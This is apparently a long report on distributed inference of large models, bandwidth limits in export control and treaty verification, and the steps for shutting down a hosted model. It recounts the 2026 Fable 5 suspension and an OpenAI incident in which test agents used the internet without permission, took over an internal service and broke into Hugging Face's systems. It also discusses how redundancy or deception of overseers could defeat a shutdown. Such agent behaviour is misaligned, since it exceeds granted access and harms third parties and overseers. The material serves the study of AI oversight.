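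The same problem appeared with 32 users. Drafting raised output by 12.5 percent at 45 Gbit/s and 1 percent at 500 Mbit/s, but lowered it by 21 percent at 250 Mbit/s. BloomBee had already discarded about 60 percent of the candidates at the first machine, before they crossed the internet. Drafting might do better over real long-distance links, where each trip it saves takes longer.

With drafting and the model split across four machines, R1 could in theory reach 9 to 20 tokens a second, not counting computing time. Reaching 20, the threshold for usable speed given earlier, would require well-equipped machines that are fairly close together.

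### How scattered hosting fails

When a machine leaves, the KV cache for its layers is lost. Borzunov and colleagues simulated this with a 7-billion-weight version of BLOOM split into four stages. Without failures, ordinary software generated 1,024 tokens at 15.5 tokens a second. When one transfer in 1,000 failed, the software had to restart the text each time, and its speed fell to 0.48 tokens a second. When one in 100 failed, it did not finish within an hour.

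Petals avoids restarting by having the user's computer keep a copy of everything it has sent to each stage. A replacement machine can then use that copy to rebuild the lost cache. This method was slower when nothing failed, at 10.7 tokens a second, but it still produced 7.8 with one failure in 1,000 and 2.2 with one in 100.

Recovery would take longer with R1. After 10,000 tokens of conversation, the replacement machine would need 143 MB of earlier activations, which would take another 11 seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s, and would have to process them again. If the machine did not already hold the right layers, it would also have to download 42 GB of weights, which would take nearly an hour at that speed. If each machine dropped out once a day on average, a chain of eight would break about every three hours, so a dependable service would need spare machines for every part of the model.

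When a model is split across chips of different speeds, the slowest machine limits the speed of a busy pipeline, and the faster ones sit idle. Parallax gives faster GPUs more layers, within the limits of their memory, and BloomBee leaves out machines whose chips or connections would slow the pipeline down. A count of all the gaming PCs in a country therefore overstates how many could usefully host a model.

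Long prompts delay other users' answers. Jin and colleagues found that a prompt can involve up to 1,000 times as much data as a decode step, and that tokens queued behind it sometimes waited hundreds of times longer than usual. On a 100 Mbit/s link, a single 10,000-token prompt to R1 could hold up everyone else's answers for 11 seconds. Their system, MoLink, splits prompt data into chunks and sends decode data first. Other answers can then continue, but all the prompt's data must still cross the link.

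Scattered hosting also depends on people who may be unreliable or change their minds. Borzunov and colleagues warned in 2022 that the machines holding a model's first layers can reconstruct the user's text, and that a faulty or malicious server can return wrong results. They also expected too few users to contribute hardware, and suggested rewarding those who did. Prime Intellect's project checked contributors' results, and when a machine failed, the project's software dissolved that machine's group and reassigned the work. A machine's owner, or a company that rents it out, can also withdraw it.

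These recovery methods also make a model harder to shut down. If every layer has several hosts, switching off one machine only causes a pause. Removing every host of any one layer stops the whole network until another machine loads that layer. In Petals, servers announce which layers they hold in a shared directory, so an investigator with access to it could see which layers have few spare copies.

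### Slow use and fast agents

One patient user could probably run R1 across eight home machines at a few tokens a second, although no published experiment has shown this. For such a user, the claim that ordinary computers cannot host a large model is too strong. Writing 100,000 tokens, as an agent might during a long task, would take 5 to 11 hours at 2.5 to 6 tokens a second. The single server of H20s that ran the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro would write the same amount in six to nine minutes.

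Even when slow output is acceptable, splitting a model across the internet is often not the easiest way to run it. Petals was attractive in 2022 because the alternative, offloading BLOOM to ordinary memory, took at least 5.5 seconds per token, as the GPU had to fetch every weight. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so they run much faster from ordinary memory. The $10,000 server that runs DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second is faster than the eight-machine estimate for R1. For models of this size, a regulator has more reason to worry about single well-equipped computers than about networks of home PCs.

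The claim holds up much better for large numbers of agents. A 100 Mbit/s link can carry the activations of about 870 R1 tokens a second, including prompt tokens. DeepSeek's service processed about 1.6 new prompt tokens for every token it generated. At that ratio, one chain could generate about 340 tokens a second. Matching the service's total output of 1.9 million tokens a second would take about 5,800 chains, or 46,000 machines, not counting spares. Compressing the activations to 8 bits could halve the number of machines.

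The claim that large models need their hardware in one place holds up best for fast agents. Adding chains of machines allows more conversations at once but does not make any of them faster, because every token still has to pass through a whole chain. An agent that must write hundreds of tokens a second needs its hardware in one place, though a single server can be enough for a model like R1.

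## Capping link speeds as a policy

Slow links limit fast agents and large services more than they limit a single user who is willing to wait. Some policies would deliberately slow links. A government can restrict sales of chips with fast links, an inspector can limit the traffic between groups of chips in a data centre, and a developer can limit the traffic that leaves the building. These measures can make it harder to train new models or steal existing ones, but they do not stop a model from running on hardware that already holds its weights.

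### The US export threshold of 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, set a threshold for link speed in October 2022. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

1. Its inputs and outputs could together transfer 600 GB/s or more. This counts both directions but leaves out the chip's connection to its memory.
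2. Its arithmetic score was 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

For example, a chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800. BIS reviewed most license applications with a presumption of denial. The rule also covered chips that someone could program to reach 600 GB/s, so a manufacturer could not comply by putting a removable software limit on a fast chip.

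NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and a score of 4,992. But this control covered only chips that met both, so NVIDIA could keep selling to China by slowing the links. It made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with NVLink at 400 GB/s. The H800's PCIe connection provides up to another 128 GB/s, for a total of about 528 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100's NVLink alone.

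The slower links make almost no difference to inference for one user. If eight chips split R1 by tensor parallelism, using H800s instead of H100s adds less than 0.01 ms per token. Transfers for a 10,000-token prompt take about 150 ms instead of 68 ms. The rule set no limit on the size or speed of a chip's memory, which matter more than link speed for running a model.

### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

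Training moves far more data between chips than inference does, so slower links harm training more. DeepSeek nevertheless trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Zhao and colleagues explain that its engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training because the weakened NVLink made it inefficient. They used pipeline and expert parallelism instead, and gave each server eight 400-gigabit network cards, one per GPU. They also reduced traffic by limiting each token's experts to at most four servers.

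Working around the slower links took engineering effort and some of the GPUs' capacity. During training, up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 handled communication instead of arithmetic. The full effect of the slower links is uncertain, because DeepSeek has not published results from the same training run on H100s. But the threshold did not prevent a Chinese company from training a leading model.

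The limit was also mild. The H800's NVLink is still four times as fast in each direction as a 400-gigabit network card, so we can learn little from this case about how DeepSeek would have coped with a much lower limit.

### Why BIS dropped the threshold

In October 2023, BIS removed interconnect bandwidth from the tests that decide whether a chip is restricted. BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the earlier rule were nearly as good for training AI models as the chips it covered. Under the new rule, a score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip, however slow its links were. The A800 scores 4,992 and the H800 about 15,800, so both became restricted.

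BIS also restricted some weaker data-centre chips according to their performance density, which is the arithmetic score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For example, a chip with a score of 1,600 fell into the most restricted class if its density was 5.92 or more. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily, a trade news service, said the density test was aimed at buyers who might connect many small chips to match a large one. The concern is justified only if buyers can connect small chips well enough, and DeepSeek's success with slower links suggests that they often can.

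The rule left out chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres. Many gaming GPUs are in this group, and a chain of them could hold R1 and run it slowly.

### The US rules in late 2026

BIS has since eased its policy on some chips with fast links. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, allows case-by-case decisions on exporting chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China. To qualify, a chip must have an arithmetic score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, though the exporter must report it and have an independent US laboratory confirm it. The H200's NVLink runs at 900 GB/s, one and a half times the 2022 threshold.

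A limit on memory bandwidth affects inference more directly than a limit on link speeds, but a limit of 6,500 GB/s is too high to prevent inference. Each chip just below that limit could contribute up to about 175 R1 tokens a second.

Another rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers Chinese companies that use chips in other countries. BIS (2026) said its purpose was to stop remote computing from undermining the restrictions on physical shipments. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides computing power above a total score of 12 million to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

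That score equals about 760 H100s. At the rate of DeepSeek's own service, 760 chips could serve nearly 39,000 conversations with R1, so the threshold is far too high to cover a single copy of a model.

The November rule accounts for networks differently from the 2022 rule. According to Morrison Foerster, it adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work over a network as if they were one facility. A company therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting its chips among connected sites.

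### Allowing inference but blocking training

An international agreement might let companies keep serving existing models but forbid them to train larger ones. Inspectors would then need a way to tell whether a data centre is serving models or training them. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but are hard to connect to chips outside the group. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested the underlying idea on real hardware.

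The idea relies on a difference between training and inference. In large training runs, many copies of a model process different text at the same time, and each copy calculates how the weights should change. These changes, called gradients, are as numerous as the weights, and the copies must combine them after every step. In inference, each copy answers its own requests without data from the others.

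Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate how much bandwidth R1 needs for training and for inference. Its gradients take up 1,342 GB at 16 bits, and each copy of the model must send and receive that amount at every step. With one step every 10 seconds, the traffic is about 270 GB/s in both directions combined. For inference, they assume that a 72-GPU rack handles 10,000 tokens a second per GPU at two bytes per token, or 1.4 MB/s. Training therefore needs well over 100,000 times as much bandwidth.

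The estimate assumes that each group of chips holds a complete model. If a model is split across groups, activations also have to pass between them during inference, and the difference becomes much smaller.

### The 2026 prototype

The test cluster had two servers with two A100s each, connected by 100-gigabit Ethernet. Every 15 seconds, a program on each server recorded the total data the server had sent and received. In a real inspection, the AI company would install the program, agree on a limit with an outside inspector and give the inspector access to the readings.

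Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained two small language models, one of them a mixture of experts, across both servers. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s during training. When a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model answered text requests on one server, the traffic was around 10 KB/s. For this cluster, Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s, which is far above the text traffic and far below the training traffic.

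Generating images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels at one request every two seconds caused traffic peaks of about 700 KB/s, close to the 1 MB/s limit. A server that made images twice as fast would probably exceed the limit in normal use. Short videos took longer to compute and caused less traffic. The researchers suggest basing the limit on the kind and number of requests a cluster handles. The cluster's size matters too, since their estimate for a 72-GPU rack running R1 is already above 1 MB/s.

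Loading a model onto the GPUs also broke the limit. At 1 MB/s, loading R1's 671 GB would take almost eight days. An inspector could allow occasional bursts or measure total traffic over a longer period. Alternatively, a server that the inspector trusts could store the weights and check that they belong to a permitted model before passing them on.

The researchers then tried DiLoCo, the best-known method of low-communication training. In DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the groups combine their changes only occasionally. With one exchange every 500 steps, total traffic for an 8-billion-weight Llama model fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The exchanges still caused bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which easily triggered an alert set at 1 MB/s.

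A hard limit would have been less effective against this run than the alert. At 1 MB/s, 10 TB takes nearly four months to send, but 100 GB takes about 28 hours, so the limit would only have delayed a model of this size. By comparison, a single exchange of R1's gradients would take more than 15 days.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect simple monitors to take a couple of person-weeks to deploy. The inspector sees how much data moves but not what it contains. However, the researchers acknowledge that the prototype has serious weaknesses. The monitor is ordinary software on the company's own machines, so the company could easily falsify its readings. It also watches only some of the possible connections, and readings 15 seconds apart can miss short bursts. A second alert, for more than 2 GB in an hour, partly makes up for the missed bursts. Amodo, which worked on the same problem at the same time,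 built a limiter that uses separate network processors, which might be harder to tamper with.

The prototype's test on four GPUs is also weak evidence about how the method would work in a large data centre. Production services often split a model across many servers, which the prototype did not test. It also left out small research experiments, which use much of the computing power at AI companies, and scientific work such as weather simulation. Even a perfect monitor of this kind could not detect training that stays inside one group of chips, or identify which model a group is running.

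### Traffic shaping

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a more elaborate design for large data centres. Operators would divide their hardware into "pods", each just large enough to run the largest permitted model. In Lucid's example, a pod is a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs with 13.5 TB of accelerator memory, and the largest permitted model has 6 trillion weights, Lucid's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Fable.

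A device at the edge of each pod limits traffic to 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. This is 125 times the prototype's limit, but it applies to 36 times as many GPUs. Lucid Computing calculates that a fully loaded pod would receive 5 to 6 MB/s of text or up to 60 MB/s of images. The limit should therefore not affect an ordinary service.

Pods can't contact one another directly. Every request goes through a router that sends it to a random pod. This makes it hard to train a larger model by joining several pods into a pipeline, because each pod would need to reach the particular pod that holds the next layers.

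Lucid estimates the slowdown for someone who tries to train a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times the permitted size:

1. Training needs about 8 bytes per weight, or 480 TB in total. That takes at least 16 pods, even counting the slower memory in each rack.
2. Without restrictions, each pod could contribute about 12,000 tokens a second.
3. Each token's activations take up 32 KB and must cross the 15 boundaries between pods once forwards and once backwards, which makes about 1 MB per token. The traffic limit reduces each pod's contribution to about 127 tokens a second, so training is roughly 94 times slower.
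4. Only about one pod in 16 holds the layers that a token needs next. Random routing therefore makes training another 16 times slower, or about 1,500 times slower in total.
5. If the activations can be compressed to a quarter of their size, the total slowdown is about 370 times.

Lucid gives a slowdown of about 350 times as a cautious lower bound, and a slowdown of 1,000 to 10,000 times as more likely. If training were 370 times slower on the same hardware, a run that normally takes 440 racks three months would take 10,000 racks about four years.

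These numbers come from an analysis that Lucid had Anthropic's Claude generate, and Lucid had not yet built the system when it published them. They also depend heavily on the assumptions. The slowdown would be a tenth as large with a limit of 10 Gbit/s, and it would also be much smaller for a model only twice the permitted size. Lucid adds that auditors would have to control which pods share a router and how much storage each pod contains.

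Random routing would make ordinary service more expensive. A follow-up question would usually reach a pod with no record of the conversation, and that pod would have to process the whole text again. DeepSeek's service reused results for 56 percent of its prompt tokens. Without that reuse, it would have had to process about 2.3 times as many. Operators would also have to move web searches and code execution outside the pods, because a pod could only receive requests and return answers.

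A stricter alternative is to record a pod's traffic and rerun some of the requests on separate hardware to check that the answers match. Lucid Computing accepts that this could give stronger guarantees. But the inspector's hardware would need the model's weights and users' unencrypted requests, which companies and governments may refuse to hand over. Lucid presents traffic shaping as a measure that data centres could introduce first.

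### Better training methods and reinforcement learning

All these designs assume that training will continue to need much more traffic than inference. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* supports this for conventional training. Epoch AI calculates that a developer using a 10 Gbit/s internet connection with a 100 ms delay could send a full set of gradients in under a second only for models of up to 560 million weights. It assumes dedicated fibre links of 6 million Gbit/s for a 72-trillion-weight model trained at 23 sites.

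Those links would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. Distance alone is therefore a weak barrier for a large company. Inspectors would have to find and limit every connection between the sites.

Low-communication training narrows the bandwidth gap between training and inference. If R1's copies combined their changes every 500 steps instead of every step, average traffic would fall from 270 GB/s to about 540 MB/s. That is still hundreds of times the prototype's limit, but only about twice what Lucid's limit allows in both directions combined. A model of R1's size could also train inside a single pod, which Lucid does not claim to prevent.

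Researchers keep improving these methods, so a limit that blocks a training run today may not block it in a few years. An agreement could provide for regular reviews and lower limits, but inspectors can't lower a limit below the traffic that permitted inference needs.

Reinforcement learning is a more immediate difficulty. In this form of training, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek used it to develop R1 from V3. Producing the attempts is inference, which can take up most of the computing. Epoch AI notes that this work is easier to divide among sites than conventional training, as Prime Intellect's project also suggests.

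The machines that produce the attempts do occasionally need updated weights. Sending a large model's weights under a strict limit would take days, so the limit's effectiveness depends heavily on how carefully inspectors control model loading. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their method may not work against reinforcement learning and leave the question to later research. Lucid's estimates also leave out reinforcement learning within a pod.

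### What a limited data centre can still run

If a limit allows inference, any model that fits inside the boundary can run, including a dangerous one. Lucid's pods are designed to run the largest permitted model at nearly full efficiency, so if that model turned out to be dangerous, the limit would not slow it down and somebody would still have to shut it off.

Some inference is still possible even when a boundary splits R1 in half. The table compares three link speeds, and its third column gives the maximum for a two-stage pipeline, counting only the activations that cross the link.

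| Link, speed in one direction | Time to send R1's gradients once | R1 tokens per second across the link | Time to copy R1's weights at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400-gigabit network card (50 GB/s) | 27 seconds | 3.5 million | 13 seconds |
| Lucid's limit (125 MB/s) | 3 hours | 8,700 | 1.5 hours |
| Prototype's limit (1 MB/s) | 15.5 days | 70 | 7.8 days |

At 1 MB/s, two servers that each held half of R1 could serve three users at 20 tokens a second each. Long prompts would be slow because the activations for 10,000 tokens would take more than two minutes to cross the link. Expert parallelism would be impractical because it can move up to 10 MB per token. A limit this strict between servers would therefore rule out the expert parallelism DeepSeek uses for its public service, but a few people could still use the same model.

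### Limits on outgoing traffic

Developers can also make a model's weights harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the servers that hold them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic does this in its ASL-3 security measures, a stricter level of protection it introduced in 2025. This works because the weights are a very large file, while the model's answers are usually small.

| Model | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
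|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits | 671 GB | 1.5 hours | 6.2 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits | 336 GB | 45 minutes | 3.1 days |
| A 6-trillion-weight model at 8 bits | 6,000 GB | 13 hours | 56 days |

R1 is only an example, because anyone can download its weights. For a secret model, the limit gives the developer time to notice a transfer and cut the connection, but it helps little if nobody is monitoring the link. The developer should also plan for the smallest version of the model that still works well. The 228 GB version of R1, for example, would take about two days to transfer at 10 Mbit/s.

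Legitimate traffic determines how low the limit can be. In February 2025, DeepSeek's service generated 168 billion tokens a day. At Lucid Computing's average of four bytes per token of text, that is 672 GB, almost exactly the size of R1's weights. A single limit for the whole service would therefore have to allow enough traffic to send out one copy of the weights every day.

Limits on individual servers can be much tighter. One of DeepSeek's decode servers produced about 14,800 tokens a second, or 59 KB/s. Copying R1's weights at that speed would take 131 days. Servers that produce images or video would need higher limits, so they would have less protection.

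Limits on outgoing bandwidth do not help against distillation or against someone who carries the weights out on a drive, and they cannot recover a copy that has already left.

US export law protects model weights less than it briefly appeared to. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a control category for certain weights, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule formally removed the category.

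A developer's own copies of a model can keep answering requests under a limit on outgoing bandwidth, because text takes so little of it. If one of those copies becomes dangerous, the developer has to stop it some other way.

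## Stopping a model that its developer hosts

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and run them on servers they own or rent. The fourth premise of the 2023 argument, that the owners of the hardware can and will stop a model, is easiest to defend in this case. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested that premise. In both, the company had the technical means to act well before it did.

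### The order of action

A large service includes more than accelerators. Load balancers receive the requests and pass them to servers with free capacity. Management software watches the servers and replaces any that fail. Agents also need a program called a harness, which carries out each action the model writes, such as running a command, and sends the result back to the model as a new request. The harness may run on a customer's computer, far from the model.

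To stop a model completely, the developer has to deal with all of these parts, in roughly this order:

1. Notice the problem. The alarm may come from monitoring software, staff, customers or another company.
2. Decide to act. Somebody with the authority to stop the model has to conclude that the danger justifies it.
3. Block users and agents. The load balancers refuse new requests for the model.
4. Revoke credentials. Staff cancel the passwords and keys that the agents hold, so that programs the agents have already started can't use them.
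5. Stop inference on every server. This clears the weights from the accelerators' memory but leaves the copies in storage.
6. Prevent a restart. Staff turn off automatic recovery, and also failover, which moves work to another site when one site stops.
7. Preserve the weights and logs, so that investigators can work out what happened.
8. Confirm that no copy is still running.
9. Move services that depend on the model to another one.

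Blocking new requests usually takes effect fastest, because a harness can't carry out a next action without a reply from the model. Answers already in progress continue briefly. At the speed of DeepSeek's service, 20 tokens a second, a 2,000-token answer would finish within 100 seconds. But blocking public access may not affect the company's own researchers, who often reach the servers by another route, so the developer still has to stop the servers too.

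A stopped model may restart automatically, because management software normally treats a stopped server as a fault and starts a replacement. DeepSeek-R1's weights take 13 seconds to copy over a 400-gigabit network card, so the replacement could soon be answering requests.

Deleting the weights would prevent a restart, but it would also prevent investigators from testing the model. A developer can instead lock the weights in restricted storage. Staff may also have to suspend the routine deletion of logs. For example, GitHub (2026) told its customers that Anthropic deletes Claude Fable 5's prompts and outputs within 30 days. When OpenAI investigated the July incident, it examined files that agents had written three months before it detected the break-in.

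Moving dependent services is the last step, but the developer has to prepare for it much earlier. If customers have already tested a replacement, a shutdown disrupts them less and is easier to decide on.

### Who can act at each stage

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system as a ladder with six rungs. Cutting the power is the last rung because it is the least precise and most costly response. The table summarises the ladder. The last column adds signs of failure that an operator could look for, which are inferences and do not come from the report.

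| Rung | Action | Who can act | Why it might fail | How failure might show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough | Outsiders report damage first |
| 2 | Disconnect from the network voluntarily, revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about | Activity continues from unfamiliar accounts |
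| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control | The same behaviour continues after the developer's servers stop |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | Servers at the site still answer |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the company that rents out space at the site | Many companies must act, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable | Traffic still enters or leaves the site |
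| 6 | Cut grid electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | The site has backup power, or the agent uses computers abroad | The site keeps running |

If the developer hosts the model and no copy exists elsewhere, the first three rungs should be enough to stop it. A developer that rents its servers may also need the data-centre operator's help. The last two rungs matter if these companies fail to act. Colgan and colleagues conclude that US authorities could not legally cut a model's power fast enough.

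Colgan and colleagues list four reasons why the earlier rungs could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, perhaps for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act. The AI system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Finally, people may take too long to agree that they have lost control. A capable system could cause any of these failures by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge, so the developer can't treat the failures as independent and assume that several are very unlikely to happen at once.

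*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies shutdown measures by the part of the system they affect. These intervention levels range from chips and buildings to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out a shutdown and may not be the developer. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one internet address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole site.

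The two schemes don't match exactly, because a narrow action high on Brown's ladder can do less damage than a broad one lower down. Disconnecting one building affects fewer people than disabling a model for every customer in the world. The number of machines switched off can also be a poor measure of disruption. One of DeepSeek's decode servers handled about 700 answers at a time. Switching it off to stop one agent would interrupt hundreds of other users, while cancelling that agent's account would interrupt nobody else.

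Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that anyone who orders a shutdown should first establish:

- where the incident is coming from
- which action, or combination of actions, would stop it with the least disruption
- who controls that action, and how to reach them
- how to check that it worked.

If a customer misuses a commercial model, the developer may only need to block an address or restrict an account. Stopping an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several broader measures, and more organisations would have to coordinate. US lawmakers have proposed bills that would require AI kill switches, but a switch is of little use to somebody who does not know which measures are needed or which organisations to involve.

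### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury secretary about it on 11 June.

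The government contacted Anthropic the next day. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model, but a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that there had been no sign of concern before the warning. The models were still online when the deadline passed.

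Anthropic received the written directive at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

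Several public records help establish when access ended. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) copies the notice from Anthropic's status page. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) has the notice from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which sold access to the models through its Bedrock service. The most exact evidence is in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute, and the 36th attempt succeeded but the 37th failed.

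| Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down | Axios |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written directive | Anthropic |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | IsDown |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 | Willison |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | Pingoru |
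| 9:59 p.m. | Willison's requests start to fail | Willison |

Willison lost access about nine hours after the phone call and 4 hours 38 minutes after the directive. Other users lost it at about the same time, around 10 p.m. according to Axios. Negotiation probably caused some of the delay, because Anthropic's leaders kept talking to the administration after learning that the rules were coming. It is unclear when engineers began the shutdown, so the technical work may have taken much less than four and a half hours.

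The suspension notice appeared 69 minutes before Willison's access ended, so anyone relying on it alone would have concluded too early that the model was unavailable. Status pages can also make a suspended model appear available. Netlify, a web-hosting company that resold access to Fable 5, reported failing requests at 4:25 a.m. on 13 June. It marked the incident as resolved two days later, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026), although the model was still suspended.

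### Other companies' clouds and customers

Anthropic could not carry out the whole suspension alone. AWS revoked access on Bedrock at Anthropic's request, which made AWS one of the intervention owners, in CSET's terms. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also offered Fable 5, but it is uncertain exactly when their customers lost access.

Many more companies had built the model into their own products. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot programming assistant on 12 June. Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when the model would return. The suspension did not require these companies' cooperation, because they were passing requests to servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Once those servers stopped accepting requests, the model stopped working in every product. With an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1, any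 of these companies could have kept running its own copy.

Customers who could switch to another model had an easier time. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and the error message Willison received recommended one of them, Opus 4.8. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, automatically moved customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) lists Notion's disruption as lasting 18 days and 19 hours.

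Moving users suddenly like this can overload the replacement model. Opus 4.8 began producing more errors than usual at 10:03 p.m., four minutes after Willison's access ended, and the problem lasted 12 minutes, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). The timing may be a coincidence, since IsDown's status history (2026) lists problems with Anthropic's models almost every day that week, and the company did not link these errors to the suspension. A developer that plans to redirect users still needs to check that the replacement has enough spare servers.

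Security teams found Mythos 5 harder to replace. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that companies had been using it to find software vulnerabilities and test their defences. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban, arguing that it took the best models away from defenders. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

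Access returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that it was working on AWS the same day. Customers of Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry regained access soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic could restore access this quickly because it had kept the weights.

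The returned model had a new safety filter. Anthropic reports that the filter blocks the technique found by Amazon over 99 percent of the time, but that it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

This episode is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a very widely used model in one evening. Anthropic says Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. The episode is weaker evidence that a developer could stop a dangerous model, because the government was worried about what users might do and the model did nothing to resist. The public records cover only access to the model, so they don't show whether Anthropic stopped every server that held the weights. A customer whose request fails can't tell whether the servers have stopped or only access has been cut off.

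The suspension was broad because Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from everybody else. A few weeks earlier, the government had asked it to remove a single telecommunications company from Mythos. Anthropic could identify that customer, and a source told Herrera and Nolan that it removed the company quickly.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of the model-sharing site Hugging Face's systems. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, was also involved.

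The models ran in OpenAI's internal evaluation environment while this happened. The agents started some programs on other companies' machines, but still depended on OpenAI's servers for each new decision. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point by ending the tests.

| Date | Detection and response |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using the internet without permission |
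| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a hacking test and advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal software service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
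| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and takes its first containment measures |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the research model's family has stopped, and OpenAI locks the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference for the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version from the same family and shuts it down |

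The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in began. Monitoring had worked, and staff had correctly identified which test was responsible. They could have stopped the test but decided they did not need to. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

On 5 July, the responders treated the problem mainly as a security fault in one service. They rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses they had found and allowed the tests to resume two days later. Incident response leaders did not yet realise how significant the communication between the agents was. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, one day after the restart. A developer that stops a model therefore also needs a rule for restarting it, which should require an explanation of the model's behaviour as well as a repair to the system it damaged.

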